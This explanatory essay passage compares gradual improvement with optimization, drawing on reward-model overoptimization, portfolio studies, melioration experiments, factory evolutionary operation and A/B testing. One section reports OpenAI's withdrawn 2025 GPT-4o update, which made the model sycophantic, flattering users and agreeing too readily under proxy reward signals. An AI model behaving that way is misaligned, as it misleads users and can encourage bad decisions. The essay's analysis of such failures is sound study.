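Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy did worse than the baseline in all five cases. The chatbot experiment had a similar design to Gao and colleagues', with a larger reward model supplying the "true" reward, and its result agrees with theirs. Adding the χ² penalty improved the outcome in every case. In traffic and glucose, the gain was about 85 per cent of that from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic it was only 11 per cent. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, and a policy that stays near the baseline can apparently do little to reduce that cost. For the chatbot, each answer is a single decision, so penalizing actions is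 the same as penalizing states, and the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty.

These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer who has only the proxy cannot do. They also found that the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer guessing the strength would probably still do better with it than with KL. Five runs are too few to show how bad the worst cases are. With a KL penalty on states alone, the median in traffic was −1.34, but the standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone very badly.

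A related method works without retraining the language model. Gao and colleagues had observed that keeping the highest-scoring of n answers eventually makes the results worse as n grows. Audrey Huang and her colleagues prove this in "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" (2025) and propose an alternative that also uses a χ² penalty, to decide which answers to accept. Generating more answers doesn't make its results worse.

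### Optimal portfolios against equal weights

Investors can test optimization on a long record of real data. Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to calculate the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk, given the averages, variances and correlations of the assets' returns. In practice, investors have to estimate these from past returns. A much simpler rule, often called 1/N, is to put the same amount of money into each asset, which requires no estimates.

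In "Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal weighting (1/N) with 14 versions of the optimal portfolio on seven sets of monthly returns. Several versions corrected for estimation error. Each month they estimated the weights from the previous five or ten years of data and recorded the return in the following month. None of the 14 consistently beat equal weighting.

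The main measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. For a set of US industry sectors, the optimal portfolio had a monthly ratio of 0.38 when its weights were calculated from the same returns used to test it. With weights calculated from earlier returns, its ratio fell to 0.08, while an equally weighted portfolio had a ratio of 0.19.

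The main cause is that average returns are very hard to estimate. If a share earns 0.5 per cent a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, then ten years of data give its average with a standard error of 0.46 per cent. The optimizer invests most in the shares whose averages the data happen to overstate. DeMiguel and colleagues derived a condition for how many months of data, M, an optimizer needs to beat equal weights on average. If the investor knows the variances and correlations and has to estimate only the averages of N assets, it is:

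M > N/(S*² − S₁²)

S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio, and S₁ is that of the equal-weight portfolio. With 25 assets and Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, the optimizer needs about 3,090 months of data to beat equal weights. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated returns resembling those of the US stock market and estimated everything from the data. Plain optimization then needed about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

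Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in "In Defense of Optimization" (2010) that the problem was poor estimates. They argued that no sensible investor would use the average return of the last five years as a forecast, since it can imply that shares will earn less than cash. They built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios using much longer records or simple assumptions, such as equal expected returns for all assets. With equal expected returns, the optimizer only has to minimise risk, which depends on variances and correlations that are easier to estimate than expected returns. The optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones on later data.

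The two papers are compatible. DeMiguel and colleagues showed that optimizing on poor estimates can be worse than using no estimates, and Kritzman and colleagues showed that modest but plausible inputs can make optimization worthwhile. Smith and Winkler's advice to correct the estimates before maximizing fits both results. But the corrected versions that DeMiguel and colleagues tested did not consistently do better than using no estimates, so the correction also has to be good.

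Neither paper tests amelioration. Both compare optimization based on estimates with a simple rule, and 1/N is not a method for improving an existing portfolio; it may be better or worse than the one an investor now holds. To test amelioration, researchers would have to start from investors' actual portfolios, adopt only changes that passed a test against those portfolios, and follow the results.

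Such a test would also need a lot of data. Suppose an equally weighted portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.12, an alternative has a true ratio of 0.15, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. An investor would need about 600 months of returns from both portfolios for even a 50 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the alternative is better. An ameliorator who insisted on this evidence could keep equal weights for fifty years, while an investor who followed Kritzman and colleagues would switch based on a plausible assumption and, according to their results, would usually gain.

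## Laboratory experiments on people who improve step by step

Unlike the computer methods in these trials, which followed their rules exactly, people who improve something by hand have to notice for themselves what their changes do. In a series of laboratory experiments, many participants picked the better-paying option at almost every step but ended up earning less than they could have. Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan named this pattern "melioration" in 1980, when most of the evidence came from animals.

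### How the better option can lower the total

Someone who meliorates shifts towards whichever option is more rewarding now and ignores how the shift changes later rewards. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, applied the idea to choices that people spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save. They argued that in such cases people can reliably choose options that are worse than others by their own preferences.

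Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of the last ten choices that went to A. A pays 6 − 4x and B pays 5 − 4x, so A always pays 1 more. The average payoff at a steady x is:

x(6 − 4x) + (1 − x)(5 − 4x) = 5 − 3x

A person who always picks B therefore earns 5 per choice, and one who always picks A earns 2. Each choice of A pays 1 more than B immediately but reduces each of the next ten payoffs by 0.4, a total loss of 4.

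Going back to B also lowers payoffs at first. Someone who has always picked A and switches to B receives 1, then 1.4, then 1.8, all less than the 2 that A gave. Their total catches up with what A would have given only after the sixth choice. A person who considers only the next payoff will give up after the first choice of B.

In other cases melioration stops at a mixture. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, imagine a person who lives on free hamburger and free caviar and enjoys caviar less the more of it he has eaten lately. If a hamburger is always worth 4 to him and caviar is worth 10 − 8x, where x is caviar's share of recent meals, he eats more and more caviar until it is no better than hamburger, at x = 0.75. Every meal is then worth 4, the same as if he ate only hamburger. The best share is x = 0.375, which gives him an average of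 5.1 per meal. But at that share caviar is worth 7 and hamburger 4, so to stay there he has to keep choosing hamburger for most meals even though he would enjoy caviar more.

Herrnstein's *Rational Choice Theory* describes a general tendency to settle where all the options in use earn the same average return. This differs from maximizing only in some environments. If today's choice has no effect on later payoffs, always taking the higher payoff maximizes the total.

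### The money machine

In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues describe, 17 people had ten minutes to earn two cents at a time by pressing one of two keys. The wait after one key was always two seconds shorter, but pressing that key lengthened later waits after both. Nobody maximized their earnings, and all but one person used the quicker key more often. More than 40 per cent used it at least nine times in ten, although using it every time would earn only 67 per cent of the maximum.

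The 1993 paper adds five experiments with 224 students and others at Harvard and the University of Chicago. Participants operated a "money machine" on a computer screen, usually by pressing a key that dropped a coin from one of two hoppers. After practicing, they played for real money, typically about $10 for an hour or less. In most experiments they could see each coin's value and their running totals, but the instructions did not mention that a choice affected later coins.

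One version closely matched the example with A and B. The better-looking hopper always paid 0.3 cents more, but someone who used only that hopper would average 0.6 cents a coin instead of 0.9. The 20 people who played this version chose the better-looking hopper about 30 per cent of the time, so they leaned towards maximizing their earnings. In another version, the better-looking hopper delivered coins faster instead of paying more per coin, and 24 other people chose it almost 80 per cent of the time. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people can compare numbers on a screen more easily than waiting times.

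People also did worse when the effects of a choice lasted longer. In the first experiment, with 64 people, payoffs depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. On a scale where 1 means choosing exactly as a maximizer would, the 6-choice group averaged 0.81 and the 20-choice group averaged 0.67. The fourth experiment also had 64 people and used waiting times. Even when the effects lasted only three choices, or about 15 seconds, participants ended up roughly midway between melioration and the maximum.

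Impatience might explain this, so the fourth experiment tested for it by making people lose a cent with each coin in one of the two rounds. An impatient person who kept choosing the faster coin would then slow their losses in the long run. People did slightly better in this round, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In the last experiment, 36 people did the waiting-time task with different instructions. One group got no hint. Another was told that repeated choices might change the speed of payment. The third was told which option would speed up both payments and which would slow both down.

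| Instructions | People | Choices of the better-looking option, final third | Came close to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 12 | 86% | 0 |
| Medium hint | 12 | 73% | 1 |
| Strong hint | 12 | 40% | 3 |

People given the medium hint followed it less as they gained experience. They chose the better-looking option 58 per cent of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73 per cent in the last third. When asked afterwards why they had ignored the instructions, some people said that they had not fully believed them, or that the results of their own choices had made them doubt them. In the group without a hint, the people who could state their rule most clearly (take the shorter wait each time) earned least.

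Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, also found that the form of the payoff mattered. In four experiments with the same conflict between immediate and overall payoff, participants maximized when the payoffs varied in size and meliorated when they varied in probability, though practice without rewards could overcome this melioration. Neth, Sims and Gray, in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, frequently told participants what they could expect to earn and what the best choices would earn, but this feedback did not reliably stop them from meliorating.

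### Whether the participants were being irrational

Participants don't know the payoff formula that the experimenter uses. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) asked what a perfectly rational person could have learned from the participants' experience.

They had 12 undergraduates make 800 choices each, for a reward of either two cents or nothing. If n of the last ten choices went to the option that is better in the long run, the chances of a reward were:

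better in the long run: (2/3) × (n/10)

better now: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10)

Always choosing the first option would earn $10.67 on average, and always choosing the second would earn $5.33. The students averaged $7.72, and the highest earner got $9.92. Seven clearly favoured the option that was better at the moment of choice, three favoured the other, and two had no clear preference.

Sims and colleagues then built a learner that has unlimited memory and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It has to work out how many past choices matter, which histories are equivalent, and how often each option produces a reward after each kind of history. The learner isn't told that only the count n matters, which reduces the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices to 11 different situations.

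Given each student's own choices and rewards, the learner estimated halfway through the session that always choosing the long-run option would be the worst strategy for about half the students. For most of the session, its estimates correlated with what the students did next, at between 0.5 and 0.9. When the learner made its own choices, it mostly meliorated too. When it chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials to learn that the long-run option was better, which would take a person almost 24 hours in the laboratory.

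One reason is that random choices hardly ever produce the history that makes the long-run option pay well. Ten random choices all land on the long-run option only once in 1,024 times. Favouring that option three times in four does not solve the problem, because the other option then pays nearly every time the learner tries it. The learner did much better when it repeated its previous choice three times in four, whichever option that was. Ten long-run choices in a row then come up about once in 27 times, and the learner could learn the task in roughly the number of trials that the students had.

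This account fits much of the earlier evidence. Cutting the relevant history from ten choices to five made the learner about a hundred times faster, and Herrnstein and colleagues had found that people also did better with shorter histories. Rewards that vary in probability give less information per trial than rewards whose size is visible, which may be why Tunney and Shanks's participants found them harder.

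The strong-hint results are harder for this account to explain, since those participants knew the direction of the effect and only three of the 12 came close to the maximum. But the hint did not tell them how large the effect was, so they still had to discover that it outweighed two extra seconds of waiting. Sims and colleagues also concede that their learner starts with unusually few assumptions. Someone who expected a straight-line relationship could learn faster. Their analysis can settle whether the students' choices made sense given what they had seen, but not whether the students explored the task well.

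Their learner is designed to maximize its long-run reward, but it still meliorates. Seeking the optimum and seeking an improvement both require knowing how a whole pattern of choices performs, and the participants mostly saw how single choices performed. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that people would do better by seeking the optimum.

### Improvement in what

Melioration in this sense differs from amelioration. In the example with A and B, the overall outcome is J(x) = 5 − 3x. An ameliorator compares values of J, so one who always picks B would reject any move towards A. The meliorating participants were instead raising a proxy objective, because they compared A's payoff with B's at the current x, and A's is higher at every x.

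Small steps would have worked if people had measured improvement correctly. If someone who always picks A switches one choice in ten to B, the average rises from 2 to 2.3, and nine more such steps raise it to 5. J is a straight line here, so there is no local optimum to get stuck in. The experiments therefore test how people measure improvement at least as much as they test improvement by small steps, and in this kind of task people went wrong because they measured improvement incorrectly.

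To measure J, a person has to keep to one arrangement until the effects of the previous one have worn off. In the students' task, a person could choose one option 40 times in a row, then the other 40 times, and ignore the first ten results of each. Comparing the rewards from the remaining 30 trials of each would identify the better option more than 99 per cent of the time, and would use 80 of the 800 choices. Nothing in the task suggested doing this. An engineer who knows that a furnace takes six hours to settle would wait that long before measuring, but one who doesn't suspect a delay has no more reason to wait than the students had.

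### Searching a rugged landscape

In *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014) gave people a task based on the NK model, in which, unlike in the money machine, the value of each part's setting can depend on other parts. After a success, people searched close to their present solution. After failures, they gradually searched further away. Making the task more complex had no direct effect on how far people searched, but it had an indirect effect by changing how often they succeeded and failed.

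This rule is sensible because a wider search is the way off a local optimum, but the participants gave up on nearby improvements too early. Ten independent switches, each with one right setting and all equally valuable, illustrate what may be lost this way. A person who doesn't know which settings are right can change either one switch or three at once, chosen at random.

| Switches already right | One change helps | Three changes at once help |
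|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 30% | 18% |
| 8 | 20% | 7% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |

Failures become more common as the solution gets better, so someone who responds to failure by changing more switches does so when that is least likely to help. With nine of the ten switches right, someone trying them one at a time has a 60 per cent chance of failing on the first four, even though an improvement is still possible.

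An average rule like this may describe few of the people it was derived from. *Cognitive microfoundations of search* points out that simulation studies have assumed that everyone searches in the same way and responds only to feedback on performance. The students in Sims and colleagues' experiment differed widely on the same task.

### What carries over to engineered systems

Most of these participants worked alone for an hour or less, for a few dollars, on a task they had never seen. They could not consult a log of past results, run a simulation or ask a colleague. Engineers usually can, so the experiments cannot show how often engineering teams make the same mistake. The experiments may also make some problems look easier than they are, because a student could try several hundred choices in a session, while a company that revises a system twice a year might wait a decade for 20 results.

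Learning programs can meliorate even though they are not impatient. Sims and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Sakai and Fukai that a wrong representation of the task leads to melioration under a fairly broad class of learning rules. One such rule is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. If the designer treats every choice between A and B as the same situation, the program assigns the same future rewards to both actions, and the only difference left is that A's immediate reward is 1 higher. The program will learn to prefer A, however much weight it gives to later rewards. If the designer includes the last ten choices in the description of the situation, the program can learn that B is better, but it must learn about 1,024 situations instead of one.

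## Records of systems improved while in use

The students at the money machine had no routine for separating the lasting effect of a choice from noise. Factories have had such a routine since *Evolutionary Operation* (Box, 1957), which argued that a plant should produce both its product and information on how to improve it. George Box was a statistician at Imperial Chemical Industries in Manchester, where trained technical staff were scarce, so he designed a method that ordinary plant workers could use during normal production.

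### One cycle of evolutionary operation

The plant's workers make small planned changes near the current settings, repeat them until an effect can be distinguished from random variation, and then move the settings in the better direction. They experiment on the plant itself because the best settings in a laboratory are often not the best at full scale, and they keep the changes small because a conventional experiment would need changes large enough to spoil some of the product (Rutten, 2015, *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*).

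Suppose a plant runs a reaction at 120 °C for 60 minutes, and the yields of identical batches vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each cycle has five batches. One uses the current settings, and the other four cover each combination of a slightly lower or higher temperature and a slightly shorter or longer time.

| Temperature | Time | Yield in first cycle | Average yield over nine cycles |
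|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 60 min | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| 118 °C | 57 min | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| 122 °C | 57 min | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| 118 °C | 63 min | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| 122 °C | 63 min | 79.5% | 80.4% |

The effect of temperature is the average yield of the two hotter settings minus that of the two cooler ones. After one cycle it is −0.3 points with a standard error of 1, which is too uncertain to be useful. After nine cycles it is +1.2 with a standard error of 0.33, so the workers can be confident that hotter is better. The effect of time is −0.4, little more than one standard error. They therefore move from 120 °C to 122 °C, keep the time at 60 minutes and start a new set of cycles. The move should gain about 0.6 points, half the measured effect, because it raises the temperature by 2 °C and the effect was measured over 4 °C.

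The trials lose almost no yield, because two of the four changed settings are worse than the baseline and two are better, and together they average 80.0 per cent. The gains and losses balance as long as the changes are small enough for yield to follow roughly a straight line. The design also includes settings where both variables change, so it would find the better position of a machine whose two switches help only when both are on.

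Box gave no fixed rule for when to change a plant's operating conditions or by how much, and left those decisions to a committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician. Bender, Douglass and Kramer, in *Evolutionary Operations*, recommend studying only one or two variables and displaying the results on a board in the plant. Since one cycle is not enough to estimate the noise, they take a first estimate from earlier work.

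Writers disagree about whether evolutionary operation is optimization. Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, calls it an "optimizing technique", while Rutten prefers "improvement methods" because the steps may end at a local optimum. The method fits amelioration well, since the workers compare each step with the present settings and can stop after any of them.

### Results in factories, and why few used the method

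Rutten's review includes some large gains. In 1971, Hunter and Chacko reported that a chemical manufacturer increased its throughput of polymer latex by about 25 per cent after varying the temperature, the stirring rate and the time taken to add an ingredient. In 2005, Kvist and Thyregod reported a 45 per cent higher yield from the fermentation of an industrial enzyme. A stone-crushing plant that kept adjusting its crusher's speed had a potential gain of 5 to 20 per cent over a fixed speed, because the stone varied and the machine wore down.

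A pet food manufacturer used the method to keep its pellets' moisture on target by adjusting two temperatures during baking. After 18 hours the moisture became unstable. The staff switched to controlling the flow through the oven and the moisture of the pellets entering it, which brought the final moisture back to target. They later traced the problem to a rainstorm that had made the air more humid. An improvement may not last when conditions change, which is a reason to keep testing after a success.

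Few such reports exist, however. Rutten's table of work published after 1966 lists many laboratory studies of fermentation but only six entries from industry, and two of those apparently contain no results from a real process. Rutten suggests that companies may use the method without publishing, and that engineers in the 1970s turned to models based on physics and chemistry instead.

In a 1974 survey of companies by Hahn and Dershowitz, the most common reason given for not using the method was managers' reluctance to disturb a process that was already producing. Lowe found in a paper from the same year that supervisors distrusted statistical tests that contradicted their experience, and refused any trial that might produce substandard goods. This caution also slowed the method where it was used, because supervisors usually allowed only the smallest measurable changes. If the plant in the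 example could vary the temperature by only 1 degree either way, the effect would halve, and establishing it equally well would take 180 batches (36 cycles) instead of 45 batches.

The number of variables was another obstacle. A full cycle needs 2ᵏ batches for k variables, which is 64 for six variables and 1,024 for ten, plus any run at the present settings. Every batch provides evidence about every variable, so the method is less wasteful than it looks. With six variables, 64 batches measure each effect slightly more accurately than nine cycles do with two. But the workers can't move to better settings until the cycle is complete, and by then the process may have changed. In Rutten's simulations, testing only a fraction of the combinations greatly reduced the number of measurements needed to reach the optimum.

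Rutten also used simulations to find the best chance for each set of cycles to have of detecting a real effect. The best chance rose with the number of variables, but when there were many variables, a wide range of values worked almost equally well. For a process that drifts or gives results slowly, Rutten recommends accepting a lower chance of detection and moving sooner. An ameliorator who takes small, reversible steps can therefore act on weaker evidence for each step than someone who makes a single large change.

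Simplex was the only modification of Box's method that Lowe knew factories had used to any extent. It replaces the worst of a small group of settings with its mirror image on the other side of the group, and needs only one new measurement per move. In Rutten's simulations, Simplex did better than Box's method when there was little noise, but worse when there was a lot of noise or more than three variables.

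### How often tested changes help

Most of the factory's obstacles don't apply to websites. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users, keeps the old version for another group, and can compare the two within days. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that the larger companies start more than 100 A/B tests every business day.

Most of the changes do not help. Statsig, which sells testing software, reproduces success rates that Kohavi and colleagues collected, along with the risk that a change has no real effect even though it passed the test.

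| Source | Share of tested changes that helped | Risk that a passing change is a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analyst | 20% | 11.1% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb | 8% | 26.4% |

The companies count successes in different ways, so the figures are rough. Still, we would expect a low rate like Bing's from a search engine that engineers had already optimized heavily.

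Many people think that a 5 per cent significance level means a 5 per cent chance that a winning change is useless. Kohavi and colleagues show that this chance also depends on the success rate s:

false-positive risk = α(1 − s) / [α(1 − s) + ws]

Here α is the probability that a change with no effect passes as an improvement, which is 2.5 per cent in the usual two-sided test. The probability that a real improvement passes is w, assumed to be 80 per cent. If a company tests 1,000 changes and one in ten helps, 80 real improvements and about 22 changes with no effect will pass.

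Adopting a useless change is less serious than adopting a harmful one, but Spotify's *Statistical Methods* points out that a team may then spend months extending a feature that has no benefit. Spotify's teams run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so even a small error rate can produce hundreds of misleading results.

Small tests with surprising results are the least reliable. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a website that published a test of two landing pages. Of 82 visitors to the old page, 3 did what the site wanted, compared with 12 of 75 on the new one. The site reported an improvement of 337 per cent and a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi and colleagues had never seen a gain anywhere near that size in the tens of thousands of tests they had been involved in. They estimated that the test had only a 3 per cent chance of detecting a realistic improvement, which makes the false-positive risk 63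 per cent even at Microsoft's success rate. To reduce the risk to 5 per cent, the site would have needed a p-value below 0.0016.

To reduce false positives, Kohavi and Chen propose extending only selected experiments, which adds little to the total running time. The right standard of proof also differs between companies. Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) studied randomized trials in Amazon's supply chain and concluded that the customary 5 per cent significance level was "far from optimal" for deciding what to introduce. They recommend using a company's own past trials to set the level, so an ameliorator can base the required confidence, 1 − δ, on evidence.

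### Few large tests or many small ones

A company with a limited number of users also has to decide how many ideas to test. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the right number depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very successful ones.

In their model, each idea has an unknown value, and a test with n users estimates that value with error variance σ²/n. After seeing the results, the company adopts every idea it expects to be beneficial, and its payoff is the total value of the adopted ideas.

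Suppose the company has enough users for either one large test, with a standard error of 0.5, or 100 small ones, each with a standard error of 5. The table gives the average gain from each plan for two kinds of idea.

| Value of the ideas | One large test | 100 small tests |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 gains 1, the rest lose 1 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| One in 1,000 gains 100, the rest lose 1 | 0.10 | 10 |

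A small test is nearly useless for ideas of the first kind. Most of these ideas are harmful, so the company should adopt one only if its estimated gain exceeds about 27, and hardly any estimate will be that high. A large test identifies most of the good ideas. For ideas of the second kind, a gain of 100 is obvious even in a small test, so it's better to run small tests on 100 times as many ideas.

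In *A/B Testing*, an early version of the paper, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) base the choice between large and small tests on whether the third moment of the distribution of values (roughly the average of their cubes) is finite. If it is finite, large tests are better, because the first few users add very little useful information. If it is infinite, small tests are better, because the first users add the most.

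They then analysed about 1,505 experiments at Bing, where the average test involved some 20 million users. The estimated distribution of gains had such fat tails that a gain twice as large was only two to four times as rare. Under a normal distribution, values more than four standard deviations above the mean are about 700 times as rare as those more than two above it. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary, and that smaller tests of more ideas would increase profits almost in proportion to the number of ideas. Bing could test 20 per cent more ideas just by no longer rejecting some before the experiment.

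This conclusion comes from a model fitted to past tests, not from a trial in which Bing changed its policy. The model also ignores losses during the test and the cost of producing ideas, although Azevedo and colleagues argue that including these would not change the main result. Employees may also run out of good ideas while the company still has users available for more tests.

Kohavi and colleagues' advice to distrust surprising gains is compatible with a search for rare large ones. A "small" test at Bing could include a million users, which makes the error small compared with a very large gain, whereas the landing-page test had 157 visitors. A fault in the measuring software could also look like a huge success, so a company that tests many ideas on few users should repeat its successful tests.

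The Bing data are a reason not to settle for just any improvement. If a few ideas provide most of the total gain, a company that stops after its first small success will miss most of the possible gain. It can still judge every change against the baseline, but it has to keep looking for better ones. It may also be unable to predict which changes will have large effects. According to Bing (2013), experiments that were not meant to affect revenue often raised or lowered it by 1 per cent.

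### The GPT-4o update

The value of a comparison with the baseline depends on what it measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

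OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

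Before release, the combined model generally did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's document describing how its models should behave already had an entire section against sycophancy. But none of the checks before release measured it. OpenAI did compare the new model with the old one, as an ameliorator would, and the new one was better on the measured indicators. Proxy objectives had failed in much the same way in simulations.

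More of the same testing would not have helped, because a larger A/B test would have established more precisely that users liked the model, and a test of every combination of the changes would have used the same indicators. The first account also cites too much attention to short-term feedback as a cause. A user can rate an answer immediately but may need weeks to find out that a model has been encouraging a bad decision. Participants in the melioration experiments had a similar difficulty.

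OpenAI limited the harm because it could return to the baseline. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This took about 24 hours. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and restoring the old model could not undo decisions that users had made on the new one's advice.

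OpenAI has since promised to measure sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good. This seems sensible, but vague unease among testers will sometimes stop a good update. The accounts don't include how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such warnings are. They also have no figures for how much each change contributed, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

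### Gradual failure and wholesale success

Some gradual projects never produce an improvement. Rehn and Lindahl (2012), in *Muddling through in innovation*, studied a new lawnmower engine that failed bit by bit to become a successful product. They introduced the term "sliding" for the role of small steps in such a failure. They also complained that researchers who use Lindblom's idea of muddling through mostly look for cases that ended well.

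One engine is not enough evidence to estimate how often gradual development fails, but it illustrates the risk of using the previous prototype as the baseline. Developers can improve on every prototype and still end up with an engine worse than those already on sale. For a product that nobody uses yet, the relevant baseline is what customers would otherwise buy.

*Power of Incrementalism*, an annotated reading list, includes a success for a single large plan instead of incremental improvement, the Central Arizona Project, a huge irrigation system in the south-western United States. Construction began in 1973, took 20 years and cost more than $4 billion, and the account on the list calls the result an engineering marvel. A single large plan suits a canal because most of the canal is useless until it carries water to the people who need it. But praise for the engineering doesn't show that the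 water was worth $4 billion, or that smaller measures to save water would have achieved less.

The same list includes a failed fish project in Turkana, Kenya. Aid workers blamed several things, including poor consultation with local communities, too little monitoring and a herding way of life unsuited to fishing. A gradual approach is supposed to provide monitoring and consultation, but a large project can include them too.

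The two approaches can also be used one after the other. The jet engine was designed from scratch, as Dawkins recalled, but engineers kept learning from it in use. The economist Nathan Rosenberg observed that after a decade of service, maintaining a jet engine might cost only 30 per cent of what it had cost at first.

### What the records leave out

Successes are more likely to be published than failures, so the factory reports of evolutionary operation probably include too few failures. But Biskjaer, Dalsgaard and Halskov point out in *The Same, but Better* that radical innovation gets most of the attention even though most new products are incremental. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often either approach works. The success rates of online tests are more informative because they include the failures.

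A failed change may also be valuable for what people learn from it. Cefis, Leoncini and Marengo (2024) used ten rounds of a survey of firms in the Netherlands between 1996 and 2014, and found that what firms learned from abandoned innovation projects contributed to later successes.

Most case studies also lack a comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the change. Kohavi (2016) cites a summary of medical research in which 90 per cent of large randomized experiments held up when repeated, compared with 20 per cent of non-randomized studies. In one of his examples, hormone replacement therapy, the risk of heart disease was highest when women started the treatment, but women who died early were less likely to enter the observational studies, so the treatment looked safer than it was. Similarly, a company that studied only the changes still in place after a year would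 miss those that failed in the first week.

Randomized tests solve this problem for the two versions they compare, but they don't measure a version that nobody built. A company might improve its website 50 times and still not know whether a complete redesign would have been better. None of these records compares an organization that aimed at improvement with a similar one that aimed at the optimum.

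A company also cannot work out its total improvement by adding up the gains measured in its tests. Suppose one tested change in ten works, all working changes are equally good, and a test detects 80 per cent of them. About 22 per cent of the changes that pass have no effect, and the optimizer's curse makes the passing changes that do work look about 12 per cent better than they are. The true total is about 74 per cent of the sum of the measured gains.

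Changes can also interfere with one another. Azevedo and colleagues assume that gains add up, and report that technology companies debated this assumption early on. Some wanted to test combinations of changes, as Box's workers did, but the industry mostly chose to run many separate tests at the same time. Bing's system warns experimenters when it detects interactions between tests, according to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*. To measure its true total gain, a company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year and then compare them with everyone else.
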